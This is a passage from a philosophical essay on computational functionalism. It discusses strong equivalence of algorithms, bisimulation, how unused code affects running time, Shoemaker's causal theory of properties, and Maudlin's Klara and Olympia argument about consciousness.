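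Changing the basic operations can therefore change the cognitive process. If the numbers in r2 represent something to the system, the Subtracter represents 15 and 9 at intermediate steps, which the Divider never does. On Pylyshyn's view, a correct model of a mind must include all such intermediate states, because each helps explain behaviour.

Pylyshyn's other test is that a basic operation must not depend on what a person believes or wants in a way that calls for a cognitive explanation. Steven Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, concentrate on one place and press a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the second place was further away, and many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going out in one place as another came on elsewhere. The delay no longer depended on distance, which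 suggests that Kosslyn's result came from how people understood the task rather than from the architecture of the mind.

### Objections to strong equivalence

Anderson objected that we can't use behaviour to determine which of two behaviourally equivalent models is correct. Pylyshyn replied that we can use different kinds of behaviour in different ways. A model of mental arithmetic should produce the answers, but we can treat reaction times as evidence of how much processing the answers took. A model that merely printed the correct reaction times next to its answers wouldn't explain those times.

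*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that none of the usual evidence can decide between computational models unless the types of state in a model correlate with types of brain state. This seems right at least for reaction times. If the same mental step could be a fast kind of brain event on one occasion and a slow kind on another, we could infer little from a long delay about how many steps had occurred. Researchers would then have to study mental procedures and the underlying brain processes together.

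Even rough facts about the brain can rule out some algorithms. Neurons are slow enough that a task taking less than a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. Chater and Oaksford consider an algorithm that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding it to the first. It would need a million steps to add a million and a million, yet most people can do that sum in under a second.

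Nothing similar can establish that an operation is basic. Pylyshyn admits that evidence may reveal smaller steps inside an operation but can't guarantee that there are none, and he calls primitiveness a "theory-relative notion". In the Divider's case, finding a remainder might not be a basic operation by Pylyshyn's test. In many real processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others because the circuits work out the quotient a few digits at a time.

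How someone thinks is also distinct from what mental states they have. Two children may learn different methods of subtraction and both come to believe that 42 minus 17 is 25. It would be strange to deny that they share this belief just because they used different steps. Strong equivalence seems a reasonable standard for models of how people work things out, but it doesn't follow that every kind of shared mental state requires it.

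### When are two algorithms the same?

Two systems are strongly equivalent only if they run the same algorithm, so we need to know when two algorithms are the same. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that would capture this. *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that there isn't one. The paper considers only deterministic programs that do a bounded amount of work at each step and don't interact with anything while running. If no relation works for these programs, none will work for a wider class that includes them.

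Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use either repeated subtraction or division. The subtraction version is slower, but it is closer to what Euclid wrote, and a child who can't yet divide could use it. Someone who asks for the Euclidean algorithm will usually get the division version, which suggests that people regard the two as the same. Another variant replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number, above or below. Given 12 and 20, the ordinary division method finds a remainder of 8 and then one of 4, while this variant gets 4 immediately, because 20 is 4 short of 24. On some inputs these two methods share no intermediate states, yet both are called Euclid's algorithm.

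The sorting method quicksort raises a similar question. It picks one element, separates the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeats this on each part. A programmer can have it pick the first element, a random one, or the median of three elements. People who know the method well can disagree about whether these versions are different algorithms.

The answer also depends on purpose. Suppose one program's output is the input to another. We can store the whole output, which is fast but uses a lot of memory, or run the first program again whenever the second needs another character, which is slow but uses very little. Someone writing for a tiny device has good reason to call these different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare may see the difference as only an implementation detail.

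Changing the instruction set can even remove a difference between algorithms. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly. The subtraction and division versions of Euclid's method may then become the same program, although they look different in a richer language.

Blass and colleagues also doubt that "is the same algorithm as" is transitive, as an equivalence relation must be. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly doesn't seem to produce a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. A precise relation must either count mergesort and insertion sort as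 the same algorithm or count two nearly identical procedures as different ones.

This is a good argument that no precise relation matches the ordinary notion, which is vague in the way that "heap" is. One can still define a sharper relation for a particular purpose, and Blass and colleagues expect different purposes to need different ones. That is harder to accept for minds, because whether two people share an experience shouldn't depend on how much an observer cares about memory use. Philosophers who identify minds with algorithms therefore need a relation that their theory of mind can justify.

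### Simulation and bisimulation

Computer scientists have some precise candidates. Write $x\xrightarrow{a}x'$ if action a can take a machine from state x to state x′. A relation R between the states of machines S and T is a simulation of S by T if T can match every move that S makes:

$$x\,R\,y \ \text{ and }\ x\xrightarrow{a}x' \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } y',\;\; y\xrightarrow{a}y' \ \text{ and }\ x'\,R\,y'$$

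If the machines have outputs, related states must also have the same output. R is a bisimulation if S can match every move of T in the same way.

Simulation places no limit on what else T can do, so a machine with many extra abilities can simulate a much simpler one. Bisimulation rules out such extra abilities, and it also distinguishes machines by when their options are settled. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets you choose tea or coffee, while another selects at random, as the coin drops, which one to offer. Both allow the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but there is no bisimulation between them.

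For deterministic machines, bisimulation is no stricter than requiring the same complete behaviour. If two of them have the same complete behaviour, we can pair the states they reach after the same history, and the pairing is a bisimulation. So two deterministic machines are bisimilar exactly when they have the same minimal machine. It doesn't matter how many states each has, what the states consist of or whether some are unreachable.

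If we count each instruction as an action, the Divider and the Subtracter fail to match almost at once. Weak bisimulation avoids this by treating internal steps as silent, so one machine can match the other's move by making the same move with any number of silent steps before or after it. But this ignores how long each machine takes, and the standard definition can even ignore the possibility that a machine takes silent steps forever.

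We can also compare the processors at chosen checkpoints, the starts of rounds. Suppose both begin a round with the same numbers in r1 and r2. The Divider finds the remainder directly, and the Subtracter reaches it by subtraction. If the remainder is zero, both stop with the same r1. Otherwise, both begin the next round with the remainder in r1 and the old r1 in r2. So they match at the start of every round, whatever the numbers are.

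But we have to choose the checkpoints. If we compare only the beginning and the end, we are testing only for weak equivalence. If we compare the processors after every instruction, even the phone and the desktop computer don't match. Blass and colleagues discuss an even stricter relation, which requires exactly the same states, starting states and transitions. Two programs can fail to meet it merely because they use different names for their variables. We can define each of these relations exactly and still not know which one matters to a mind.

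### Running one processor on another

An emulator is a program that lets one processor carry out instructions written for another. Suppose the Subtracter has some memory and uses it to emulate the Divider. It stores the Divider's program as data and sets aside memory for r1, r2 and r3. It then reads an instruction, identifies the operation, computes the result using its own operations, stores that result and moves on to the next instruction.

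After each emulated instruction, the memory holds exactly what the Divider's registers would have held, whatever the input. The emulated program therefore keeps its functional organisation if we describe it in terms of the Divider's states. Pylyshyn would say that the emulated architecture, not the Subtracter's own, executes the algorithm directly.

The emulation doesn't preserve the timing, because the time needed to find a remainder again depends on the number of subtractions. An emulator that took a bounded number of steps for each instruction would preserve the timing better. It would slow the program down, but it wouldn't much change how the running time depends on the input. The causal graph changes in either case. Every emulated instruction goes through the same short loop, so a fault there could affect parts of the program that never affect each other on the Divider. Integrated information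 theory is one view on which such differences matter to consciousness.

Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, argues against functionalism from the extra time that emulation can take. He imagines two machines that compute the same function for telling friends from enemies. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes, by which time an enemy may have attacked. He concludes that the cognitive behaviour a system can have depends on computational complexity as well as on the function it computes. He also cites a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov's in support, but that theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can differ between two general-purpose machines, and does not directly concern speed.

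The example shows that a theory of mind shouldn't define functional organisation by input-output functions alone, because acting in time is part of dealing with the world. Functionalists can accept this by making time part of the interface. The slow and fast machines then differ in function, so the example no longer counts against functionalism. If everything around the slow machine slowed down equally, its delay would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

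### The right organisation in the wrong way

In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) asks what a physical system must be like to have a functional organisation. He represents an organisation as a set of claims about how a system's parts affect each other, such as that input C puts part A into state U whenever A was in state X and part B was in state Y. The claims don't specify what the parts are made of. A carving is a way of dividing a system into parts and deciding when each part is in each state. On what Shiller calls the Satisfaction Account, a system implements the organisation if its parts and states, under a suitable carving, make all the claims true.

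If any way of dividing a system into parts is allowed, some odd systems have the organisation of a human brain. In Block's example, each person in China plays the part of a neuron and contacts the others by radio. Shiller's Brain Pointer is a wall of frozen brains, one for each possible brain state, with a computer that moves an arrow from each brain to the one whose state would have come next. His Number Mapper assigns an arbitrary number to every possible state of a brain and looks up the next number in a table. We can divide even this system into neurons by counting a neuron as firing whenever the current number stands for a brain state in which that neuron fires.

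Shiller thinks these systems plausibly aren't conscious, and that functionalists should restrict how a system can be carved into parts. One restriction would require that the location of one part not depend on the state of another, which excludes the Brain Pointer. Another would prevent different parts from sharing material, which excludes the Number Mapper. A third would require each part to be in one piece, which would exclude the population of China but might also exclude human brains. He suggests that the odd systems lack integrity, by which he means that the material responsible for each part and state should be cohesive.

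Ordinary computers may lack integrity too. Neurons stimulate each other directly, but numbers in memory affect each other only through a processor, which fetches them, changes them and writes the results back. The operating system may store the same value in different physical places between runs, or even during one, and adjacent addresses in a program may be far apart on the chip. Shiller compares this to a machine that takes in a frozen brain and builds another from new atoms, in the state that would have come next. His intuition is that the resulting series of brains would not be conscious.

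He finds the argument from integrity for each separate restriction rather weak, and he isn't sure that integrity is the right idea. Most of his imaginary systems violate several restrictions at once, so it is hard to tell which violation matters. Asking the systems wouldn't help, because anything with the organisation of a human brain would report experiences as a human does, whether or not it had any.

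Shiller suggests that encrypting the values in the pain-processing parts of a simulated brain might make it less likely to feel pain, without changing its behavior. Functionalists should find this hard to accept, because the encrypted values would still lead to the same avoidance, memories and complaints. If encryption could remove the pain, then pain would depend on how a system stores a state as well as on what the state does, which is a moderate structural view. Shiller could reply that something has to occupy a functional role, and that a scrambled value may not be enough of a thing to occupy one. He would then need to explain why a value is any less of a thing when the processor can unscramble it whenever it needs to.

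Shiller's restrictions count against both the phone and the desktop computer or against neither, because both keep generic data in memory, move it around and send it to a processor to be changed. On his view, a chip would differ more from either of them if it kept each value in its own fixed place and stored the strength of each connection where it used it, even if it ran exactly the same network.

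## Does every structural difference make some causal difference?

A chip that keeps each value in a fixed place and a chip that moves values around differ in what happens inside them, even when their outputs are the same. The entailment thesis generalises from such cases to every difference in structure. The parity programs are a counterexample if only the printed words count as output, but a defender of the thesis doesn't have to define output so narrowly. Code that never runs still occupies memory and can change how fast the rest of a program runs, an effect computer engineers have measured. According to one theory in metaphysics, every difference in properties is also a difference in causal powers.

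### How unused code changes running time

A processor copies instructions from memory into a small, fast memory called a cache, in blocks that are often 64 bytes long. If a programmer adds ten bytes of instructions that never run, whatever comes after them usually shifts by about ten bytes. A loop that used to fit in one block may then span two.

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions*, measured how this can affect a loop of two instructions. One subtracts 1 from a counter, and the other jumps back unless the counter has reached zero. On an Intel processor, they timed 200 passes of the loop at each of the 64 possible positions within a block, averaging 1,000 runs per position. The loop took 305 cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock, at position 0 and 495 at position 60, although the processor carried out 651 instructions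 in both cases. Normally the processor fuses the subtraction and the jump into one operation. At position 60 the two instructions fall in different blocks, so the processor handles them separately and takes about one cycle longer per pass.

Wilde and colleagues moved the loop by adding filler instructions that ran before the timing started. Poirier, Rohou and Serrano (2025), in *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers*, tested something closer to unreachable code. They compiled a set of benchmarks (standard test programs) with and without the code for a new optimisation, which they left switched off. One benchmark ran 5.28% faster with the unused code, and another, on a different type of processor core, ran 5.17% slower. Chance variation between runs can't plausibly explain either result. The code wasn't strictly unreachable, because a setting that the program reads at startup could switch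 it on, but that doesn't affect where the other instructions end up. Adding the code may also have led the compiler to translate other parts of the program differently, so the change of position might not explain the whole effect.

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* that such effects can mislead researchers. They tested whether 12 benchmark programs run faster when the compiler gcc uses its O3 optimisation setting instead of the lower O2 setting. One of the two factors they varied, both of which should have been irrelevant, was link order, the order in which a tool joins the separately compiled pieces of a program. For each benchmark they tried the default order, alphabetical order and 31 random orders. Depending on the order, O3 seemed to make the perlbench benchmark 7% slower or 8% faster. On one of their processors,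 O3 could appear to either slow down or speed up five of the 12 benchmarks.

They also varied the size of the environment, a block of text settings that Unix systems load into memory before a program starts. They lengthened a setting the benchmarks didn't use, 63 bytes at a time. For the benchmark lbm, the apparent effect of O3 ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. To find the cause, they fixed the starting address of the stack, part of a program's working storage. The size of the environment then stopped mattering for every benchmark except perlbench, which copies the environment into another area of memory. Fixing the address of that area removed most of the remaining effect.

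Changing the environment doesn't alter the program. The environment often includes the user's name, so the same program might take different amounts of time for two people because one has a longer name. If every functional difference made a different computation, the two people would be running different computations.

Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, found that changing the link order could slow a program by as much as 57%. Their tool places a program's functions, stack and other stored data at random addresses, and moves the functions and the stack again every half second while the program runs. The total running time is then a sum of times under many random layouts, which tends towards a normal distribution, so researchers can use standard statistical tests. They compared O3 with O2 in another compiler, LLVM, on 18 benchmarks. Nine showed a significant change, and three of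 those became slower. Across the whole set, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.264).

Later work also finds layout effects, though often smaller ones. *DeTRAP* (2024) used 100 layouts of each benchmark. Layout changed performance by 1% or more, while repeated runs varied by less than 0.1%. In *How to benchmark* (2026), Scherer describes a gap of perhaps 10% between two implementations that should have been equally fast. His group traced the gap to the position of the code by making 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants added. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that the names programmers choose in source code can affect performance.

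Structural differences that look irrelevant often have effects, but the entailment thesis requires that they always do. In the experiment by Wilde and colleagues, the loop took 305 cycles at position 0 and 307 at position 32, a difference within the timer's margin of error. Unreachable code at the end of a program may not displace anything.

The evidence that unused code affects energy use is weaker still. In *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment*, Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues (2023) took 30 mobile web apps and removed the functions for which their analysis found no callers. The apps then loaded slightly faster and transferred fewer bytes, but the fall in energy use wasn't statistically significant. The faster loading doesn't carry over to ordinary compiled programs, because it depends on the browser having to download and parse a web app's unused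 code.

Layout effects also depend on the size of the unused code, and hardly at all on what the code would do. Suppose two programs are identical except that an unreachable branch would print "error" in one and "fault" in the other. The branches are the same length, so every other instruction has the same address in both programs. We would expect the two programs to take the same time to run, although they differ in structure.

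### Self-inspection and memory errors

Some programs read their own instructions as data. To detect tampering, a game might add up the bytes of its code when it starts and refuse to run if the total, called a checksum, differs from a stored number. Suppose the parity counter does this with a stored number of 200, and adding an unreachable line changes the total to 217. The program now stops instead of counting. The new line never runs, but it changes the program's ordinary output because other instructions read it.

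This isn't an exception to the theorem about minimal machines, because the two programs no longer have the same complete behaviour. It does show that a line can affect the output even if no input can make it run. But a checksum can't detect every difference. If the total is a single byte, it has only 256 possible values, so among any 257 versions of the program at least two have the same total. If the programmer changes the stored number to 217, the longer program goes back to counting parity exactly as before.

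Hardware faults can also make unreachable code matter. Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in memory, so that a jump to address 0100 goes to 1100 instead. The processor will carry out the instruction stored there, even if no input could have reached it. Engineers sometimes fill the unused memory of small devices with instructions that restart the device, so that a misdirected jump does less harm. Attackers misdirect programs deliberately, for example by overwriting a return address, the stored location where the processor resumes after a function call. This can send the program into code it would otherwise never run. The defence in *DeTRAP* protects these addresses.

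If such faults belong to the interface, the "error" and "fault" programs differ in function, because a misdirected jump could make them print different words. But an unreachable instruction that adds 0 to a number would give the same result as one that multiplies it by 1, even if a fault ran them. The two instructions would still differ in the bits that encode them, and perhaps in timing. To claim that there is always some difference like this, we need a general reason to think that every structural difference must make some causal difference.

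### The causal theory of properties

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's theory of properties seems to supply one. *Causality and properties* (Shoemaker, 1980) begins with a man who takes a pill and gets a rash. Taking the pill caused the rash because the pill was penicillin and the man was allergic to it. On Shoemaker's theory, a property is the property it is because of what it contributes to causal relations like this one. A property usually has an effect only in combination with other properties. For example, being knife-shaped gives an object the power to cut bread if the object is also hard, but not if it is made of foam.

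In his book *Physical Realization*, Shoemaker divides a property's causal profile into two kinds of feature. Forward-looking features concern what having the property helps to cause, and backward-looking features concern what can cause something to have it. If C(F) is the causal profile of property F, the theory implies:

$$C(F)=C(G)\ \Rightarrow\ F=G$$

Rupert, in *The Causal Theory of Properties and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes Shoemaker's own formulation, that "properties having the same causal features are identical". It follows that different properties always differ in their causal features. We can then argue for the entailment thesis:

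1. If two systems differ in structure, one has a property that the other lacks.
2. No two properties have the same causal profile.
3. So the two systems differ in their causal powers.
4. Every difference in causal powers is a difference in function.
5. So the two systems differ in function.

Shoemaker argues for the theory partly from how we learn about properties, which is through their effects on us and on our instruments. If two properties had all the same causal features, no observation could show that there were two, and we couldn't refer to one rather than the other. A critic can accept this and still think there are two properties that we can't tell apart.

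To compare two computers in our world, the argument needs only the claim that no two properties within any one world share a causal profile. Shoemaker (2011), in *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity*, separates this from another claim he also held, that a property has the same causal profile in every possible world. The second claim would not be enough by itself, because several properties could each have the same profile essentially. *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* describes a view of this kind, on which each property is distinguished by a quiddity, an underlying nature that goes beyond anything the property causes.

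The step from premise 2 to the conclusion about powers may also fail. Even if a property has a unique profile, a system that lacks it could get the same powers from several other properties together. This is possible if a property is something over and above its powers, but not if it just is a cluster of powers, because then anything with all the powers in the cluster has the property.

### Different properties in the same role

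David Lewis defended a rival picture in "Ramseyan Humility", a paper published in 2009. He imagined a complete and true theory of physics, and replaced its names for fundamental properties with variables, as he had earlier done with mental words:

$$\exists x_1\ldots\exists x_n\; T(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

The resulting sentence states that some properties are related in the way the theory describes. Any observation that supports the original theory supports this sentence equally well. But Lewis thought that different properties could have filled the same roles. In another possible world, the property that has the role of charge here might have the role of mass, and vice versa, and no experiment could detect the difference. He concluded that we can know the roles but not which properties fill them.

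Lewis's swaps compare different possible worlds, so they conflict with Shoemaker's view that profiles are essential, but not directly with the weaker claim. Refuting the entailment thesis for systems in one world would take something like two properties, charge-1 and charge-2, that worked in exactly the same way in every combination. Two chips could then be alike except that one had charge-1 wherever the other had charge-2. They would differ in their properties, and arguably in structure, but not in any power. Lewis's general view that fundamental properties can occur in almost any combination seems to allow such a world, but Shoemaker's theory rules it out.

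This possibility wouldn't help a functionalist who wants to treat the parity programs as functionally the same. An extra line of code consists of ordinary charges in memory cells, not a hidden nature, and different patterns of charge affect a probe differently. Lewis and Shoemaker would agree about that. Their disagreement affects whether the entailment thesis has exceptions, but any exceptions would be differences that no engineer could build or detect.

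Richard Swinburne also objects to Shoemaker's theory in *Properties, causation, and projectibility* (1980). He argues that we have grounds for attributing a power to something only if we know the power's effects, and that every effect consists in something having a property. If that property is also just a potential to produce further effects, we never reach anything that could justify attributing a power at all.

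The four-state parity counter has a similar problem on a small scale. It has two states for an even number of ones, and a zero takes each to the other. We need to know whether these two states are different before we can know whether they have different effects. Automata theory avoids this circularity by taking the outputs as given, so it can merge the two states. If everything is a power, there are no outputs to take as given.

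Shoemaker could reply that the whole network of causal relations determines all the properties at once. This works less well if the network is symmetrical. Suppose property A causes C, property B also causes C, and A and B together cause D. If we swap A and B, all of these laws stay the same, so their places in the network don't distinguish them. Yet there must be two properties, or having both would be no different from having one. A system with A and a system with B still respond differently if we add B to each, because the first then produces D while the second continues to produce C. So the entailment thesis can survive this case, provided that we can mention B when we describe what the systems would do.

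### Arrangement and number of parts

The premise that every structural difference is a difference in properties is open to question. Structure includes how many parts there are and how they are arranged, whereas Shoemaker's examples are mostly properties of single things. He also didn't think that everything we can say about an object picks out a genuine property. Being fifty miles south of a burning barn, for instance, makes no difference by itself to what an object can do. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* attributes to Shoemaker and many others the Eleatic Principle, on which a supposed property that makes no causal difference isn't really a property. Someone who accepts this principle has to show that a structural difference makes a causal difference before counting it as a difference in genuine properties, but that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

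Most differences in arrangement pass this test. A left glove and a right glove have parts of the same sizes at the same distances from one another, but only one fits a given hand. A computer whose circuits are a mirror image of another's might compute in the same way but not fit the same socket. Swapping two memory chips that are alike in every respect, including what they store, changes the arrangement in one sense, since each slot now holds a different chip, but the computer has the same powers as before. If this counts as a structural difference, it is a counterexample to the entailment thesis. Otherwise, the thesis applies only to differences in the kinds of parts a system has and how parts of those kinds are arranged.

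Lewis's metaphysics doesn't settle the matter either. *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience* quotes his claim that "There is no difference without difference in the arrangement of qualities." So two worlds with the same arrangement of qualities can't differ in anything else, including their causal relations. The entailment thesis is the converse, that systems can't differ in arrangement without differing in what they cause or would cause.

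The number of parts usually makes a difference too, but sometimes only under unusual conditions. Suppose one machine has three identical circuits and another has five, and each prints whichever answer most of its circuits give. If at most one circuit in each machine fails, both print the right answer. If two fail in the same way, the three-circuit machine prints the wrong answer, while the five-circuit machine still prints the right one. Even a part that never contributes to an answer adds mass, which makes the machine slightly harder to move.

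In other cases the difference in number is only a difference in description. We can describe a copper wire as one part or as two halves side by side without changing the wire. If someone cuts it in two lengthwise, the difference is physical, and one half can then break without the other. So it is hard to find a real difference in the number of parts that has no causal consequences, though those consequences can easily be irrelevant to what the machine computes.

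### Function at one level, structure at another

William Lycan, in his 1987 book *Consciousness*, objected to the idea that nature has just two levels, one of function and one of structure. He thought that it has many, and that "function" and "structure" are relative terms. A state or mechanism can be functional relative to the level below it and structural relative to the level above. The processor that had a remainder instruction illustrates this:

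| Who | What they take as structure | What they treat as function |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | An instruction that finds remainders | Finding the greatest common divisor |
| Circuit designer | Logic gates | Finding remainders |
| Transistor engineer | Regions of silicon | Switching a current on and off |

The programmer doesn't need to know how the remainder instruction works, because it is part of the machine that the program runs on. For the circuit designer, finding remainders is a function that different arrangements of gates could perform. Similarly, in biology, we treat the contraction of muscle cells as part of the heart's structure when we explain how it pumps blood, but as the cells' function when we explain how the proteins inside them pull on each other.

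This supports a version of the entailment thesis. If two machines differ in what a programmer calls structure, they will normally differ in what a circuit designer calls function. But it makes the thesis less worrying for functionalists, because we can't infer a difference in function at the programmer's level from a difference at a lower one. Two chips with the same instruction set but different circuits differ in function for the circuit designer and may not differ for the programmer. And if physics has a lowest level, its parts can't have a structure that is function at a lower level still. Any hidden natures of the kind Lewis allowed would be found at that lowest level.

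On Lycan's view, even someone who identifies pain with the firing of certain neurons can count as a functionalist, because "neuron" is partly a functional term. They have chosen a lower level than most functionalists do. This is a good reason not to treat "function or structure?" as a single question about the mind, but it leaves open which level pain belongs to.

### From causal powers to mental roles

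Functionalists define pain by the particular role it plays, not by all the causal powers of a brain. So even if every structural difference makes some difference to a system's causal powers, two brains with different powers can both have states that play this role.

Shoemaker himself gave an account of how this works, which *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* calls the Subset Account. A physical property realises a mental property if the powers of the mental property are among its own. Suppose that pain confers powers *a*, *b* and *c*, to cause wincing, distress and avoidance. One physical property confers these and *d*, the power to warm a nearby blood vessel very slightly. Another confers them and *e*, the power to delay a signal by a nanosecond:

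$$\{a,b,c\}\subset\{a,b,c,d\},\qquad \{a,b,c\}\subset\{a,b,c,e\}$$

The two physical properties have different powers, so Shoemaker's theory counts them as different properties, yet both realise pain. *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism* similarly holds that mental properties have their own distinctive range of powers, even though they confer those powers entirely through physical properties. So we can accept that every difference in properties is a difference in powers without accepting that every difference in powers is a mental difference.

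A critic can ask why *d* and *e* don't belong to pain. The Subset Account doesn't by itself determine which subset of a brain's powers is pain. Functionalists need a theory of what pain does to pick it out, and they disagree about how detailed that theory should be. They would have to choose a subset even if the entailment thesis were false. If the thesis is true, they have more differences to classify, but that is no reason to put them all in the same class.

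They can't set aside a whole class of differences in advance, either. Suppose two parts of a program run at the same time, and the program prints whichever answer is ready first. If unused code slows one part by a few cycles, the other may finish first and change what is printed. Programmers call this a race condition. Something similar happens in brains, where some neurons fire only if two signals arrive almost together. Making one nerve fibre slightly longer would delay its signal. In most places the delay might have no noticeable effect, but it would stop such a neuron from firing.

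## Can machinery that is never used matter to a conscious state?

The unused code slowed programs down or sped them up by changing the timing of the code that ran, but some idle parts don't have even that effect. Suppose a machine has a toothache for five minutes, and one part of it stays still throughout and affects nothing else. Removing that part might still change how the machine would have responded to a different input. If so, functionalism seems to allow that removing it could end the toothache. Many people find this very hard to believe, and a well-known argument against computational theories of consciousness relies on that intuition.

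### Why a part might be idle

Suppose a parity counter receives only zeros, so it prints "even" every time. The instruction that prints "odd" never runs, but it would if a one arrived. An instruction that a jump always skips would not run on any input. A branch that prints "error" if the counter's memory cell holds 2 would run only if the memory failed.

Functionalists can ignore an instruction that no input can reach, because the minimal machine doesn't include it. But they can't ignore the instruction that prints "odd", because without it the program would give the wrong output for other streams, although it would print the same words for this one. They deny that Block's bucket of water is a parity counter for the same reason.

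Parts that only a malfunction would activate count towards functional organisation if the interface includes malfunctions. Suppose two people's brains differ only in that one has an idle region that would take over if a stroke destroyed another region. If the interface includes strokes, the two brains already differ in functional organisation. It doesn't follow that the two people feel different things, since functionalists needn't treat every functional difference as a mental one.

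### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, attacks the theory that a system is conscious because it runs a suitable program. He uses Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape. Let φ be a conscious state, such as a toothache. He thinks that the theory is committed to the first two of these claims, and that everyone has good reason to accept the last:

1. Sufficiency: for some program π, tape τ and sequence of states, any machine that runs π on τ through that sequence is in φ while it does so.
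2. Necessity: a system can be in φ only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. Supervenience: two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same conscious states during that period, if they have any.

He accepts supervenience because experiences happen at particular times. A pain exists entirely while someone feels it, so it seems only what is going on then could be relevant to it. An inert object placed next to a conscious system can't remove the system's pain or give it a new one if the two don't interact.

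Maudlin asks how little a machine could do and still be running the program π. He is not arguing that water or clockwork is the wrong kind of stuff to be conscious. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water could cause a toothache, but he finds it just as incomprehensible that impulses in neurons do.

He starts with a machine called Klara that runs π. Klara can be made of anything, and he imagines clockwork that may have to be as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. We can put the troughs in any order if we give Klara a map, so we arrange them in the order Klara visits them when it runs on τ. If Klara visits a trough twice, we put another trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. On τ, Klara now moves from left to right along the row.

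The second machine, Olympia, begins as an arm that travels along the same row, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the plugs out of others. On τ, it makes exactly the changes that Klara would make. But the arm would do the same things whatever was in the troughs, so it isn't running π and performs only a trivial computation.

To supply the missing counterfactuals, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and latches it at the level the water would have at that step on τ. The arm releases each latch as it arrives. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still. If not, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a complete copy of Klara. That copy is already set to the state Klara would have been in at that step. It takes over, and the arm stops. Another copy starts if the arm reaches the end of its run.

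We can build a small Olympia for the parity counter, using the stream 1, 0, 1. Position 0 is where the arm starts, and E and O are the counter's states for an even and an odd number of ones:

| Position of the arm | Counts as state | Bit expected next | State of the copy waiting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | E | 1 | E |
| 1 | O | 0 | O |
| 2 | O | 1 | O |
| 3 | E | none | E |

If the second bit is a 1 instead of a 0, the float at position 1 moves, and the copy waiting in O takes over and goes to E, as a parity counter should. So Olympia passes through the right states for every stream, as long as we count it as being in a state when the arm is at the matching position or when a running copy is in that state. The full-sized Olympia does the same for π.

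### The contradiction

When Olympia runs on τ, no float moves. The chains hang slack and the copies of Klara are motionless. Let O be Olympia with the copies connected, and A the same device with them disconnected. Write C(x) for "x is in φ". The three claims then imply, in order:

$$C(O),\qquad \neg C(A),\qquad C(O)\leftrightarrow C(A)$$

The computational theory implies that machine O is in the conscious state φ, because it runs program π on input τ, and that machine A is not, because its arm performs only a trivial computation. But the physical activity is the same in both machines, so supervenience implies that either both are in φ or neither is. These implications conflict, and Maudlin rejects the computational theory rather than supervenience. Bruno Marchal independently discovered a version of the argument in 1988 (Scurfield 2005, *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*).

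Someone could object that O and A differ in their counterfactuals, so their activity must differ too. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons. Removing them might change where the ball would have gone on a different launch, but it doesn't change what happened on this one.

He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. We could hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, touching nothing. If a float removed the wooden block, the gears would hit the metal and jam, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals. On the computational theory, the toothache should be gone, although nothing has touched the metal. Or we could let the chains rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled them. On the same theory, the toothache would have to stop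 when the chains became too weak, even though nothing else happened then.

Maudlin then applies the argument to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and the recordings match exactly, but in between somebody cut a connection that played no part in either. He says a computationalist must allow that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second. This example is weaker than the ones about Olympia. A brain missing one connection keeps nearly all of its functional organisation, and a functionalist can say that this is enough for consciousness. In the Olympia examples, the pieces of metal disable every copy at once, so nothing is left of π except the recorded run.

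A computationalist could also give up the computational account of consciousness but keep it for intelligence and understanding, which seem to depend more on what someone would do in other situations. Maudlin thinks this fails too, because Olympia would then solve a problem intelligently when the metal is out of the way and stupidly when it is moved a few centimetres into the way. But this is less strange than he suggests, because we decide whether a student who recites a correct proof understands it by asking what they would have said about a slightly different problem. Pain doesn't seem to depend on what would have happened in other situations, so Maudlin's argument is strongest for conscious states.

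### Deleting everything a run doesn't use

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion without a strange machine. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers. Putnam had argued that almost any object implements almost any program, and Chalmers had replied by insisting that implementation also depends on counterfactuals. Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin's argument doesn't need Putnam's claim, since Maudlin assumes that the right counterfactual restrictions would block it.

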